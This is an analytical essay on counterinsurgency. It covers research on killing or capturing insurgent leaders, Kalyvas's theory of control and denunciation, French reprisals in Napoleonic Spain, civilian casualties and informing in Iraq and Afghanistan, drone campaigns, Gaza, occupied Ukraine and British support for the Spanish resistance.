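For much of the war, American special forces also raided for men ranked below these leaders. They called a raid a "jackpot" if it killed or captured its target and a "dry hole" if it did not. According to Van Horrick's *We Owned the Night, We Lost the War* (2026), the main contribution of Jonathan Schroden's *US Counterterrorism Operations in Afghanistan* (2026) is to explain why so many successful raids did not produce a successful campaign.

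The teams worked in a cycle. They found a target, fixed his location, captured or killed him, searched what he left behind, analysed what they found and passed on the results, which led to the next target. Planners expected that if the teams did this fast enough, the damage would spread and the organisation would collapse. Schroden finds two mistakes in this reasoning. First, people who lose a contact find another, often in ways outsiders cannot see, whereas a cut cable stays cut. Second, the planners mapped the enemy's network but left out the families, villages and tribes around it. The method worked better against al-Qaeda's foreign members than against the Taliban, who could blend into the population.

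Each raid also gave commanders a result to count and report as evidence of success. With so much unreliable data about the war, the number of missions became the one figure they could trust. But it measured their own effort, and they could learn little from it about how quickly the Taliban were replacing people. The raids may still have slowed the Taliban, while angering some local people, but nobody can observe how the war would have gone without them.

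### Three attempts to measure the effect

A single case cannot show what would have happened if the leader had lived, so several political scientists have collected large numbers of cases. The cases are hard to interpret, mainly because governments do not attack leaders at random. They may try hardest when they are about to win or when they are desperate.

Johnston dealt with this by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, reasoning that luck often decides which succeed. In 1916 agents working for the American army poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank half of it and was only slightly ill. Russian agents once hid explosives in a car that was due to carry the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, but his plans changed and he took another.

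Johnston found 118 attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders in 90 counterinsurgency campaigns from 1975 to 2003, and 46 of the attempts removed the top leader. Campaigns were 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year with a successful attempt than in a year with a failed one, with a margin of error from about 12 to 43 points. Governments were 32 points more likely to win. At that 27-point rate, about 12 of the 46 removals ended a campaign that would otherwise have continued past that year, and roughly three in four did not.

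The effect on violence is less certain. Johnston estimated that attacks fell by about half, but he found no clear change without adjusting for region and type of attempt. He also found that killing leaders helped governments while capturing them had no clear effect, though only 25 of the attempts counted as non-lethal.

The assumption that luck decides whether a leader is caught is weakest when an army is overrunning a movement's last refuge. Savimbi, who is on Johnston's list, died after a long government offensive had worn down his forces. Their weakness probably explains both why government troops caught him and why peace followed so quickly.

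Price studied how long groups lasted. The data cover 207 terrorist groups active between 1970 and 2008, most of which had carried out at least four attacks, including a deadly one. Price treated a group as finished once two years had passed without an attack, and estimated its risk of ending in a given year as

risk = baseline risk × e^(*βx*)

where *x* is 1 if the group has lost its leader and 0 if it has not. The loss multiplies the risk by e^*β*, and Price adjusted for other influences, such as allies and the wealth of the state, in the same way. The multiplier came out between 3.6 and 6.7, depending on how long he let the effect last. In another version it shrinks as the group ages. If *t* is the group's age in years, the multiplier is

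e^(2.17 − 0.073*t*)

This gives 8.8 for a new group, 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after twenty, by which time Price thinks there may be no real effect.

Al-Qaeda in Iraq was about three years old when Zarqawi died, so the formula gives a multiplier of about 7. If the group's chance of ending that year would otherwise have been 3 percent, his death would have raised it to 21 percent, and the group would still probably have survived. In Price's data, only 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within two years.

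Groups whose leaders died of illness or in accidents were also about 2.5 times as likely to end, though there were few such cases. If this result is reliable, at least part of the harm comes from having to replace a leader, however the group lost him.

Jenna Jordan reached a nearly opposite conclusion. Her 2009 study examined 298 killings and arrests of leaders between 1945 and 2004, and counted each as a success if the group was then inactive for two years. Only 17 percent succeeded. Wilson Quarterly's *No Martyr Left Behind* (2010) reports that the success rate was 54 percent for groups with fewer than 25 members and 9 percent for those with more than 10,000. It was under 5 percent for religious groups, and no group aged 40 or more collapsed. Of the groups that never lost a leader, 70 percent collapsed, so Jordan suspected that attacks on leaders may keep some groups alive.

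Jordan's 2019 book extends the data to 1,276 cases between 1970 and 2016. Miller (2023) reports in *Leadership Decapitation* that Jordan found Islamist groups were 2.87 times as likely as others to renew their attacks within a year of losing a leader. Jordan's explanation is that a group with a bureaucracy, local support and a widely shared ideology does not depend on any one person.

### Why the studies disagree

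Much of the disagreement comes from what each scholar counted. Jordan's 17 percent is the share of leader losses that were soon followed by the group's collapse. A group can lose many leaders but usually collapses only once, and Hamas alone accounts for 81 cases in her later data. The 17 percent figure comes from 298 cases in 96 groups. If each collapse counts once, the rate could not have been higher than 32 percent even if every group had collapsed. Seventeen percent of 298 is about 51, so perhaps half of the groups collapsed soon after losing a leader.

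The choice of comparison matters as much. The longer a group lasts, the more time it has to lose a leader, so short-lived groups are overrepresented among those that never lost one. This makes that category look fragile. Price's raw totals show only a modest gap, with 71 percent of groups that lost a leader having ended, compared with 58 percent of those that had not. The much larger multipliers appear once the model accounts for when each loss happened. The excess of short-lived groups probably also explains part of Jordan's 70 percent.

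Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, points out that if a group declines ten years after losing its leader, something else may be responsible. This doesn't undermine Price's result, since he found a raised risk of groups ending even when he limited the effect to one or two years. Her criticism of Johnston is more damaging. His data stop in 2003, and she notes that many groups survived the removal of their leaders after that.

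The studies also count different people as leaders. Price and Johnston count only top leaders, while Jordan includes senior deputies and found that losing a deputy reduces a group's activity less. Governments also choose their targets, and they attack strong groups repeatedly, which makes the attacks look ineffective. The leader of a group that is already beaten is easier to catch, so his capture looks decisive. In Tankel and colleagues, Megan Stewart adds that the features Jordan links to resilience are those of insurgent movements rather than small terrorist cells.

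The studies disagree more in their conclusions than in their findings. Removing a top leader probably raises the chance that a movement ends, especially if it is young, but most movements survive the loss. The Taliban were a poor target by any of these accounts, because by 2010 they were large, were more than fifteen years old, and had many interchangeable commanders.

### Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the opening strikes of the US and Israeli war on Iran killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader since 1989, and several senior commanders. Seven months later, according to Yeganeh (2026) in *Why Decapitation Doesn't Necessarily Defeat a Regime*, Iran had a new supreme leader, government institutions were working and the security forces still had a central part in running the country. The United States had agreed to a ceasefire by April, but Yeganeh describes the war as continuing at the end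 of September.

Under Iran's constitution, when a supreme leader dies, a council of three takes over his duties until an assembly of clerics elects a successor, which the assembly had done once before, in 1989. The armed forces also had deputies ready to replace dead commanders. Yeganeh draws on the political scientist Robert Pape, who argues that modern war is too complex for even a centralised government to direct from moment to moment. Local commanders must already be able to act without orders from the capital, so they can go on fighting if those orders stop.

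This is good evidence about how institutions replace their leaders but weak evidence about insurgency after conquest, because the attackers bombed Iran without occupying its capital or dissolving its army. Iranian soldiers still had barracks, pay and lawful superiors. They never had to choose whether to go home, join a band or make terms with the victor, as Blake's men did after Belchite and Iraqi soldiers did in May 2003. In those wars the invader had dismantled the offices as well as removing the people who held them.

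A surviving state can also give in on everyone's behalf, which scattered bands cannot do. After the United States removed Nicolás Maduro as president of Venezuela, his successor, Delcy Rodríguez, put up only token resistance to American demands. Iran's new leaders did not follow her example, which seems to have surprised Washington. *Decapitation Strikes and the Problem of Strategic Prediction* (Pascal, 2026) suggests that one reason was that analysts had spent years studying the men the strikes killed and knew much less about how their replacements would behave in office.

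## How occupiers looked for fighters and what their violence did

Occupiers in all three wars could beat almost any band that stood and fought, but they had to find it first. The American raids in Afghanistan needed a name and a place before they could begin. In February 1812 General Caffarelli, who commanded French troops in northern Spain, explained to Napoleon why he had punished so few guerrillas. In a report that de la Pisa quotes, he said he had twice crossed the country between Asturias and Saragossa but found it impossible to catch guerrillas who did not want to fight, because the population always helped them.

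### The identification problem

An occupier's soldiers wear uniforms, but insurgents are hard to tell apart from the people they live among. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas calls this the identification problem. His book *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) gives two examples of how much effort it takes to find insurgents. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam from 1966 to 1968 made contact with the insurgents. In 1993 Britain's domestic intelligence service disclosed that it spent 44 percent of its budget on the Irish Republican Army, which had about 600 fighters.

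Insurgents could usually see the occupier easily. In his memoirs, Suchet describes an officer who marched a battalion into a Spanish town and demanded rations for more men than he had. The mayor offered him 780 rations and forage for 60 horses, which matched the battalion's exact strength. Heinrich von Brandt, who served in Spain with Napoleon's Polish troops, complained that Spaniards would only tell him they did not know.

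When fighters are a small share of the population, even soldiers who guess well can end up arresting mostly innocent people. Suppose a town of 10,000 people has 100 fighters, and soldiers use a rule of thumb that picks out 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly picks out only 5 percent of everyone else. They will arrest 90 fighters and 495 other people, so about 85 percent of their prisoners will be innocent. These numbers are invented, but some coalition officers in Iraq estimated that 70 to 90 percent of arrests there were mistaken.

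Neighbours can often identify fighters much better than occupiers can. In 2006 a Shia sheikh in the Iraqi city of Tal Afar complained to Sunni members of the city council about the fighters there: "Some of you know who they are." Insurgents therefore have much to fear from the people around them. The French resistance, according to Kalyvas, lost more people to betrayal from within between 1942 and 1944 than to the Germans' own efforts.

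### Control and denunciation

Kalyvas makes no assumption about which side most civilians prefer. People's behaviour in a civil war is a poor guide to their opinions, because armed men are watching. In the South Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, a farmer could attend a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning. Each side then reported that at least 90 percent of the village supported it. In Kalyvas's theory, behaviour depends mainly on control, meaning which side's troops and officials can move around safely by day and by night.

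The theory also distinguishes selective violence, which punishes people for what they did, from indiscriminate violence, which falls on a whole group or place. Selective violence can still kill many people. By one estimate, the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, assassinated as many as 50,000 people in about fifteen years.

Indiscriminate violence often fails to deter people from helping insurgents, because obedience doesn't make them safer. If soldiers shoot one villager in ten after every ambush, regardless of guilt, a man who has never helped the guerrillas runs the same risk as one who feeds them every night. If the guerrillas also warn and hide their helpers, helping them becomes the safer choice. Something like this happened in Poland under German occupation, where members of the resistance had better identity papers than other people and, if arrested, had friends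 who could bribe officials.

To use violence selectively, occupiers need names, and they get most of them from people who come forward. Some informers believe in the cause, and others want to settle a quarrel over land or an insult. Informers also have to consider what the other side will do if it finds out. In Bangladesh in 1971, a man guided a Pakistani army column to a rebel hideout and came home to find that the rebels had killed three of his sons and kidnapped a daughter.

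Kalyvas puts this choice into a small model. A villager who denounces a rival to the occupier can expect a payoff of

*p*(*x* − *qy*)

Here *p* is the chance that the occupier acts on the denunciation and kills the rival, *x* is what the villager gains from the rival's death, and *y* is what he loses if he is killed himself. *q* is the chance that the rival's family takes revenge by denouncing the villager to the insurgents, who then kill him. Kalyvas sets *x* at 33 and *y* at 100, so the villager will denounce his rival only if *q* is below 0.33. If *p* is 0.8, his expected payoff from denouncing is 18.4 when *q* is 0.1 and −13.6 when *q* is 0.5.

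The chance of revenge depends on control, which Kalyvas divides into five zones:

| Zone | Who controls it | Denunciation | Expected violence against civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The occupier, fully | Mostly false, so the occupier ignores it | Little by the occupier; any by insurgents is indiscriminate |
| 2 | The occupier, mostly | To the occupier | Selective, by the occupier |
| 3 | Both sides equally | Almost none | Little selective violence by either side |
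| 4 | The insurgents, mostly | To the insurgents | Selective, by the insurgents |
| 5 | The insurgents, fully | Mostly false, so the insurgents ignore it | Little by insurgents; any by the occupier is indiscriminate |

The prediction for zone 3 is surprising because both armies most want to kill traitors where they are evenly matched. The theory's explanation is that people there are too frightened to name any. Kalyvas tested the theory against events in 61 villages in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the last year of the German occupation, and it fitted most of them.

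Kalyvas's theory takes as given which side controls each area, and assumes that people judge their risks by who is strong now. But an Afghan villager who expected the Americans to leave had reason to keep quiet even in a district they held firmly. Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025) have tried to combine Kalyvas's theory with Fearon's account of bargaining in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, so that a single model covers both battles and violence against civilians.

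### The information model

Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, built a different model for wars like the one in Iraq, where the occupier is strong enough to prevent any attack it knows about. The model has three players: a government with its foreign allies, a rebel group, and a community that knows something about the rebels. The government decides how much to spend on public services and on fighting the rebels, while the rebels decide how much violence to attempt. The community then decides whether to inform on the rebels.

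Let *g* be the value of the services, *v* the harm that rebel violence does to the community, and *n* the strength of local feeling in favour of the rebels. The community informs if

*g* + *v* > *n*

Only the community knows *n*. Suppose the others know only that it lies between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. If *g* is 2 and *v* is 3, there is a 50 percent chance that the community will inform. Raising *g* to 4 increases the chance to 70 percent. Raising *v* to 5 instead has the same effect, so the rebels have a reason to hold back even when they have the men and weapons to do more.

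The main example is Anbar, where people had known for years who the insurgents were. In late spring 2006 some local leaders began sharing what they knew with American and Iraqi forces. Violence rose briefly in June and July and then fell steadily until the end of 2007. Information was only part of this change, since the tribes also supplied armed men and received American money.

Berman and his co-authors tested the model with records of violence in Iraq's 104 districts and of about $2.9 billion in small American reconstruction projects, most of which local commanders chose. Districts that received more money were generally more violent, because the commanders spent it where they expected trouble. After allowing for this, the researchers found that spending reduced violence, especially when it went to small projects and from 2007 onwards. They found little sign that the much larger sums spent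 on big projects did the same.

In *Are Iraqi hearts and minds being bought?*, Blattman quotes an estimate from an earlier version of the paper that each dollar spent per head predicted 1.9 fewer violent incidents per 100,000 people, or roughly $53,000 for each incident avoided. The result is harder to interpret because American reinforcements also arrived in 2007 and moved into Iraqi neighbourhoods. A clinic may have earned goodwill that did little to reduce violence until soldiers were nearby to act on tips.

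This model assumes that informers are anonymous and that the rebels cannot punish them, whereas in Kalyvas's theory, whether people inform depends almost entirely on their fear of punishment. Anonymity is a more realistic assumption for a town with telephones than for a village where everyone can see who visits the army post.

### Civilian deaths and later attacks

If information is this important, an occupier that kills civilians should hear less from the survivors and suffer more attacks. Condra and Shapiro tested this in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), using data from Iraq's 104 districts from February 2004 to February 2009. For each district, they compared weekly attacks on coalition forces with civilian deaths recorded by Iraq Body Count, a non-profit that compiles media, hospital and morgue reports. The full data set contains 59,245 deaths that the researchers could place in a district.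 They separated killings by coalition forces from those by insurgents attacking military or government targets, and put sectarian murders and unexplained deaths in their own categories.

In Iraq, attacks on the coalition rose after its forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians. But attacks did not fall after killings by insurgents in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular, or rise after killings by the coalition in mixed areas. In a 2010 draft, Condra and Shapiro reported that the effect lasted less than four weeks.

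Heavy fighting could produce part of this pattern, because it kills civilians and may also lead to more fighting the next week. It does not easily explain why the effect reverses when insurgents kill civilians. Records of tips to the coalition provide more direct evidence. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) used newly declassified figures and found that Iraqis gave less information after government forces accidentally killed civilians.

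Civilian deaths also led to more attacks in Afghanistan, but apparently for another reason. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) found no increase in the first weeks, when a loss of tips should have had an effect, and none in response to deaths elsewhere in the country. Attacks increased later and only locally, which suggests that relatives and neighbours of the dead were joining the insurgents. According to RFE/RL, Shapiro said that avoiding two incidents with civilian casualties meant one fewer attack in an average Afghan district over the next six weeks. The 2010 paper found no similar reaction in Iraq, but two of its authors later found one in the weekly data, so the result for Iraq depends on how researchers measure it.

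In early 2011 Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai ran a survey experiment on how Afghans viewed the Taliban and the foreign forces. Their interviewers spoke to 2,754 men in 204 villages, in five mainly Pashtun provinces. A direct question about the Taliban could have endangered both the interviewer and the respondent, so the interviewers asked about policies such as prison reform. They told some men, chosen at random, that the Taliban backed the policy, told others that the foreign forces did, and didn't tell the rest who backed it. If the men who heard that the foreign forces backed a policy liked it less than the men who weren't told of any backer, the difference measured dislike of the foreign forces.

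In a survey in Afghanistan, men who said that foreign forces had harmed them or their families supported those forces less and the Taliban more. But men whom the Taliban had harmed did not become much more favourable to the foreign forces. The survey measured attitudes, which Kalyvas thinks are a poor guide to behaviour, and it left out women and most of the country's other ethnic groups.

Lyall and Isaiah Wilson argued in 2009 that modern armies are poorly organised for telling insurgents from civilians. They studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Governments won roughly 80 percent of these wars before the First World War but only about 40 percent afterwards, and governments whose armies had more vehicles per soldier did worse. Soldiers once walked between villages and bought food there, but now they live on bases and drive past, so they have less contact with villagers. Lyall and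 Wilson also compared two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 101st Airborne, which patrolled Mosul largely on foot, faced less violence than Odierno's mechanised 4th Infantry Division around Tikrit.

The comparison of divisions is weaker than it looks, because Tikrit was Saddam's home region and Mosul's police collapsed within a year of the 101st's departure. Condra and Shapiro also object to using one figure for a whole war to test claims about how villagers behave. Armies added vehicles during the same decades that empires lost legitimacy and insurgents found richer foreign backers. The study accounted for foreign support, but no data set can separate all these changes.

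### Reprisals in Spain

The French in Spain seldom had the information that selective violence requires. Napoleon had described an alternative some years earlier, during a royalist rising in western France, when he told his general to burn some farms and large villages in the Morbihan, a district of Brittany. He explained that the inhabitants would turn against the rebels only when they suffered for their apathy.

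In Navarre the French commander ordered every municipality to report where its men were. He treated missing men as guerrillas, and fined or executed those his troops caught. A mayor could report absences more safely than he could name fighters, but a man might be away for many reasons. In October 1809 guerrillas at Pamplona took down the bodies of three hanged insurgents and hung three French soldiers in their place, with a sign reading "You hang ours. We hang yours." The French then executed fifteen popular priests.

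French soldiers' own accounts describe reprisals carried out without regard to individual guilt. Louis-Florimond Fantin des Odoards, an infantry officer who kept a journal, wrote that after the murder of a cavalry officer near Oporto, in Portugal, the French sacked a village at night and killed all its men. Sébastien Blaze, an army apothecary, wrote that one cavalry regiment massacred 1,500 Spanish prisoners because Spaniards had tortured 30 of its men to death. Esdaile warns that French veterans had an interest in making the war sound unwinnable. That is a good reason to doubt their estimates of guerrilla strength, but a weaker reason to doubt their admissions of French crimes.

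Threats worked better when the French could see whether people had complied. In the summer of 1810 Fantin des Odoards was guarding a bridge over the Tagus with about 200 men. Guerrillas had stopped the surrounding villages from feeding his men, so he had local notables seized at night and held them until supplies arrived. Within four days he had wheat, oil, wine and salt pork. By contrast, an officer who demanded the names of guerrillas and got none could not tell whether the village was hiding them or had none.

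People who helped the French were in danger once the troops moved on. At Monzón, in Aragon, Brandt befriended a man and often played music with him. Guerrillas later murdered the man. At Calatayud, Brandt's Polish unit drove out the guerrillas and left a friendly town government behind. Villacampa's men came back and removed it, and the Poles had to return and retake the town. In Kalyvas's terms, the French kept turning towns from zone 4 into zone 2 for a few days at a time, which was long enough to expose their supporters but not to protect them.

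Reprisals did not stop the resistance. Espoz y Mina's force in Navarre grew several times over during them. But Espoz also offered pay and threatened the families of men who accepted a French amnesty, so nobody can say how many men joined him because of French violence. By de la Pisa's figures, only 60,000 of the 300,000 French troops in Spain were eventually free to face the allied armies, because the rest were holding down the country. Some French commanders wanted a different approach. Marshal Moncey urged Napoleon to combine overwhelming force with peace efforts based on knowledge of the local people, and Suchet tried milder rule in Aragon.

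### Where mass violence suppressed resistance

Kalyvas lists dozens of wars in which indiscriminate violence seems to have helped the insurgents, but admits that this evidence is mostly anecdotal. Nobody knows how many people would have joined the insurgents anyway. But he expects such violence to work when insurgents are too weak to protect civilians, because people will then have no alternative to siding with the occupier, however brutal it is.

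In October 1941 German troops burned two villages in northern Greece, Ano and Kato Kerdilia, and shot all 207 male inhabitants after a new partisan group killed German soldiers. Men from nearby villages then formed militias to keep the partisans out, and handed some partisans to the Germans. Resistance in the area faded that winter. In 1943 and 1944, when the Greek partisans were strong enough to shelter people and punish informers, similar massacres had no such effect. Kalyvas gives the same explanation for Guatemala in the early 1980s, where villagers who had helped the guerrillas abandoned them after army massacres because the guerrillas could not protect them.

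Lyall's 2009 study of Chechnya is the best-known statistical challenge to the view that indiscriminate violence backfires. Russian artillery there often shelled villages for reasons unrelated to recent attacks, sometimes because the gunners were drunk, so Lyall treated the shelling as close to an experiment. He matched 159 cases of shelling between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that the Russians had not shelled, and compared the number of insurgent attacks from each before and after the shelling. Attacks from the shelled villages fell by 24 percent relative to the others.

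The finding is about differences between villages, so it is weaker evidence about the war as a whole. If shelling one village angered people all over Chechnya, attacks would have risen in shelled and unshelled villages alike, and the comparison would not have shown it. Some attacks may also have stopped because people had fled. Another study by Lyall, published in 2010, again suggests that information mattered. He compared sweeps of villages by pro-Russian Chechen troops with similar sweeps by Russians alone, and found about 40 percent fewer insurgent attacks after the Chechen ones. Chechen soldiers were better at identifying insurgents, and their threats against particular people were more believable.

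Evidence from Vietnam contradicts the result from Chechnya. Matthew Kocher, Thomas Pepinsky and Kalyvas found in 2011 that American and South Vietnamese bombing shifted control of villages towards the Viet Cong. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin confirmed this in 2018 by studying how the Americans chose targets. A computer gave each hamlet a security score and rounded it to a grade, and a lower grade meant more bombing. Hamlets just below a cut-off were bombed more than almost identical ones just above it, and they later had more insurgent activity and weaker local government. The Viet Cong had a large organisation, so this fits Kalyvas's condition. It is less clear whether the Chechen insurgents were weak enough to fit it too.

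Alexander Downes studied a much larger use of force in a 2007 article on the South African War of 1899 to 1902. After the British took the capitals of the two Boer republics, the Boers kept fighting in mounted bands. The British burned about 30,000 farmhouses and moved the families into camps, where about 28,000 Boers died, most of them children. At least 14,000 black Africans died in separate camps. The last 20,000 or so Boer fighters surrendered in May 1902, and their leaders cited the suffering of the women and children as one reason.

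Downes concludes that such violence can defeat an insurgency if the population is small, the territory is limited and the insurgents have no foreign refuge or supplies. The Boers were few and had no outside refuge or supplies, but their territory was huge. Britain needed up to 250,000 troops, and divided the land with long lines of blockhouses and barbed wire. The peace terms also mattered. Britain promised the Boers eventual self-government and money to rebuild their farms, so the fighters were not surrendering unconditionally.

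Downes's conditions did not hold for the French in Spain or the Americans in Afghanistan, who faced populations of millions and an enemy with outside help. Even where the conditions did hold, the occupier mostly stopped the fighting by killing civilians or removing them from their homes, without learning to tell who the fighters were.

### Phones and drones

Mobile phones can help insurgents coordinate attacks and set off bombs, but they also let civilians pass on tips without visiting a police station. Iraq had almost no mobile service under Saddam, so Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann could test which effect was larger as the network spread. In a 2015 article, they compared areas before and after a major operator switched on new towers. Insurgent attacks fell, both across whole districts and around individual towers.

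This fits the idea that phones reduce an informer's risk, which is *q* in Kalyvas's model. But the occupier could also listen to insurgents' calls, and the study cannot fully separate the effect of interception from that of tips. The Taliban evidently thought phones were dangerous to them. In 2008 they ordered Afghan phone companies to turn off their networks at night, and destroyed towers when companies refused.

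In Africa, by contrast, Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach reported in 2013 that places with mobile coverage were more likely to see organised violence. Many African governments could not have sent troops in time even if citizens had tipped them off. The information model applies only where forces can respond to tips in time, as American forces in Iraq usually could.

Armed drones let a foreign state watch a place for days and strike it immediately, whether or not it occupies the country. Researchers have studied the American campaign in Pakistan's tribal areas most. Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi found in 2016 that militant attacks were less frequent and less deadly after drone strikes between 2007 and 2011. Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore (2019) studied the whole programme instead of individual strikes. They estimated that it reduced attacks by nine to thirteen a month, or about half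 of the roughly 21 a month that the area had suffered in the year before the programme began.

The deaths of militants could not account for all of this fall. Mir and Moore think fear of the drones caused much of it, because militants stopped using phones, travelled less and avoided meeting in groups. If so, drones reduced violence by making even unidentified fighters harder to organise. But the effect may have lasted only as long as the surveillance did. The Pakistani Taliban, who had seemed close to defeat, were carrying out hundreds of attacks a year again after 2021.

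Rafat Mahmood and Michael Jetter reached the opposite conclusion in 2023. They used wind as a source of random variation in drone strikes, because strong gusts keep drones on the ground, and found that strikes increased terrorism across Pakistan in the following days and weeks. Both results may be right. Militants in the areas where drones flew could have attacked less while their allies in the cities took revenge, and a study confined to the tribal areas would miss the attacks in the cities.

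### Gaza and occupied Ukraine

The Israeli army had exceptionally good conditions for surveillance in Gaza. The territory is about 40 kilometres long, and Israel controlled its borders, airspace and population registry before the war began in October 2023. *The Guardian* and the Israeli magazine *+972* reported in August 2025 that Israeli military intelligence had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. In 2024, *+972* had described Lavender, an artificial intelligence system that marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine's sources said the army knew that about 10 percent of these identifications were wrong. The army denies that it used Lavender to decide whom to attack and describes it as a database for checking other intelligence.

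The results suggest that identification remained hard. *The Guardian* and its partners also reported on a classified Israeli database that, in May 2025, listed about 8,900 named Hamas and Islamic Jihad fighters as dead or probably dead. The Gaza health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths in total, so the named fighters made up roughly 17 percent. The true share of fighters was probably higher, because the database would have missed unidentified ones. The army disputed the figures. In January 2026 Israeli media reported that the army accepted a total of about 70,000 dead.

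Hamas also replaced many of its losses. In January 2025 Reuters reported an American intelligence estimate that the group had recruited 10,000 to 15,000 people since the war began and that a similar number of its fighters had died. Many of the recruits were young and untrained. Israel searched for Yahya Sinwar, the group's leader in Gaza, for a year before soldiers came across him by chance and killed him in October 2024. Within days of the start of a ceasefire in October 2025, armed Hamas men returned to the streets and executed members of rival clans. Israel had destroyed much of the group's ability to fight a conventional army or fire rockets, but Hamas could still police the parts of Gaza that Israeli troops had left.

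Russian-occupied Ukraine has had much less armed resistance. In 2022 and 2023 Ukrainians killed some of the officials who worked for the occupation in Kherson, Melitopol and other towns. Since then most reported resistance has been sabotaging railways, distributing leaflets and telling the Ukrainian army where Russian troops are. No large bands like those of Navarre have appeared.

The Russians have searched hard for opponents. Soldiers at checkpoints search phones and question people about their relatives, a process known as filtration. In 2025 Ukraine's human rights commissioner said that Russia was holding about 16,000 civilians, and the United Nations has documented widespread torture of detainees. The authorities also require Russian papers for many jobs and services. A March 2025 decree gave Ukrainians without legal status under Russian law until 10 September to obtain it or leave.

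These measures probably help explain why resistance there has stayed small and secret, but there are other possible reasons. Much of the occupied land is open steppe, and many of the people most likely to resist left in 2022. Ukrainians who wanted to fight could also join a regular army on the other side of the front, which Iraqis could not do in 2003. Independent researchers cannot work in the occupied regions, and Russia and Ukraine both have reasons to misstate how much resistance there is. The Russians have clearly not stopped information from leaving. A person can send the position of an ammunition depot to the Ukrainian army without a weapon, band or camp, and the army can then hit the depot with a missile fired from hundreds of kilometres away.

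## What outside armies, money and safe territory contributed

Ukrainians under Russian occupation have their own country's regular army across the front. Resistance in Spain, Afghanistan and Iraq also drew on help from places the occupier did not control, though to very different degrees.

A friendly regular army forces the occupier to concentrate troops that it needs for garrisons and patrols. Money and weapons help insurgents recruit and keep more men, which raises *R* and lowers *Q* in the replacement equation. Sanctuary is territory where insurgents can rest, train and plan because the occupier cannot or will not enter it. It lowers *K* and *C*, the numbers killed and captured, even if the insurgents fight no better.

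### Dispersing or concentrating in Spain

Wellington usually had about 60,000 British and Portuguese regulars, while the French had more than 300,000 men in Spain in 1810 and 1811. According to *Elusive Armies & Invisible Hands* (Dugan, 1998), the French could not simply crush the smaller force because they needed men in every town, at the bridges and with each convoy to hold the country. They had to gather these men into one army to beat Wellington, and guerrillas then took over the districts the men had left. A large army also soon ran out of food, because the French lived off the land and much of Spain was poor.

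Marshal Soult's army in Andalusia shows how many men the occupation absorbed. In Theatrum Belli's *La guérilla espagnole dans la guerre contre les armées napoléoniennes*, the historian Vittorio Scotti Douglas puts its strength in September 1811 at 72,000 on paper. About 8,500 of these men were sick, and Soult could take no more than 37,000 on campaign. The remaining 26,500 or so were mostly in small garrisons or chasing guerrillas. Marshal Masséna had the same problem on a larger scale in 1810, when he could bring only 65,000 men to invade Portugal. Wellington withdrew behind the Lines of Torres Vedras, a belt of forts protecting Lisbon, and hunger eventually drove Masséna back to Spain.

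As a result, the French never had a large numerical advantage in the main battles:

| Battle | French troops present | Allied troops present |
|---|---|---|
| Talavera, July 1809 | 46,138 | 55,634 |
| Salamanca, July 1812 | 49,634 | 51,937 |
| Vitoria, June 1813 | 62,131 | about 101,400 |

When the French lost at Vitoria, more than 70,000 of their troops were elsewhere, holding northern Spain, Catalonia and Valencia, according to Theatrum Belli. Half of these men would have made the two sides at the battle nearly equal.

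The Salamanca campaign shows how guerrillas, the navy and Wellington's army worked together. Marshal Marmont, who faced Wellington, asked General Caffarelli in the north for reinforcements. But a British squadron under Home Popham was landing guns and marines on the northern coast and attacking French ports alongside local bands, so Caffarelli kept nearly all his men. Joseph set out from Madrid to help, but for twelve days, Dugan reports, guerrillas captured every dispatch the two French headquarters sent. When Wellington beat Marmont on 22 July, Joseph's force was about fifty miles away, and neither French army knew where the other was.

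The French then combined their armies and by November had pushed Wellington back to the Portuguese border. To gather enough men for this, Soult had to abandon Andalusia, which the French never recovered.

*Continuity and Change in Guerrilla War*, by Joes, estimates that the French would have needed 475,000 troops in Spain. They usually had between 230,000 and 300,000. Joes uses a common rule of thumb of ten soldiers for each guerrilla, which gives 350,000 men against 35,000 guerrillas. He then adds 75,000 to contain Wellington and 50,000 to besiege Cádiz.

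The rule of thumb is doubtful, and the conclusion depends on it. If the French needed ten soldiers for every guerrilla, they could not have controlled the guerrillas even without Wellington in the war. At five to one, 300,000 men would have been enough for everything. At seven to one, they would have needed 245,000 men for the guerrillas alone and 370,000 in all, and they often had the smaller number but not the larger. The claim that the guerrillas and Wellington depended on each other fits this middle range best.

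### British money, Cádiz and the war in Russia

Britain's control of the sea made most of its other help possible. Its ships brought Wellington's army to Portugal, carried most of the allies' weapons, food and money, and could rescue an army in trouble, as they did at Corunna in January 1809. From 1811 Britain paid about £2 million a year towards the Portuguese army, which British officers had retrained. The Portuguese supplied more than a third of the allied troops at Salamanca.

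The guerrillas received a smaller share. Wellington sent them money, arms and ammunition, and paid for captured French dispatches. British artillery also let them take garrison towns, which they could rarely do alone. In February 1813 Espoz y Mina used heavy guns landed from British ships to take Tafalla, in Navarre.

Cádiz, on the south-west coast, was the resistance's main sanctuary inside Spain. It stands at the end of a narrow strip of land, and ships kept it supplied, partly with the wealth of Spain's American colonies. The French besieged it from February 1810 until August 1812, when they withdrew because their defeat at Salamanca threatened to cut Soult off. Because the city held out, the resistance still had a government, which could commission men like Espoz and refuse to recognise Napoleon's treaties. Joseph held more territory, but by Oman's account he could not raise a quarter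 of what his government needed for ordinary expenses in late 1809, because guerrillas kept him from taxing the countryside.

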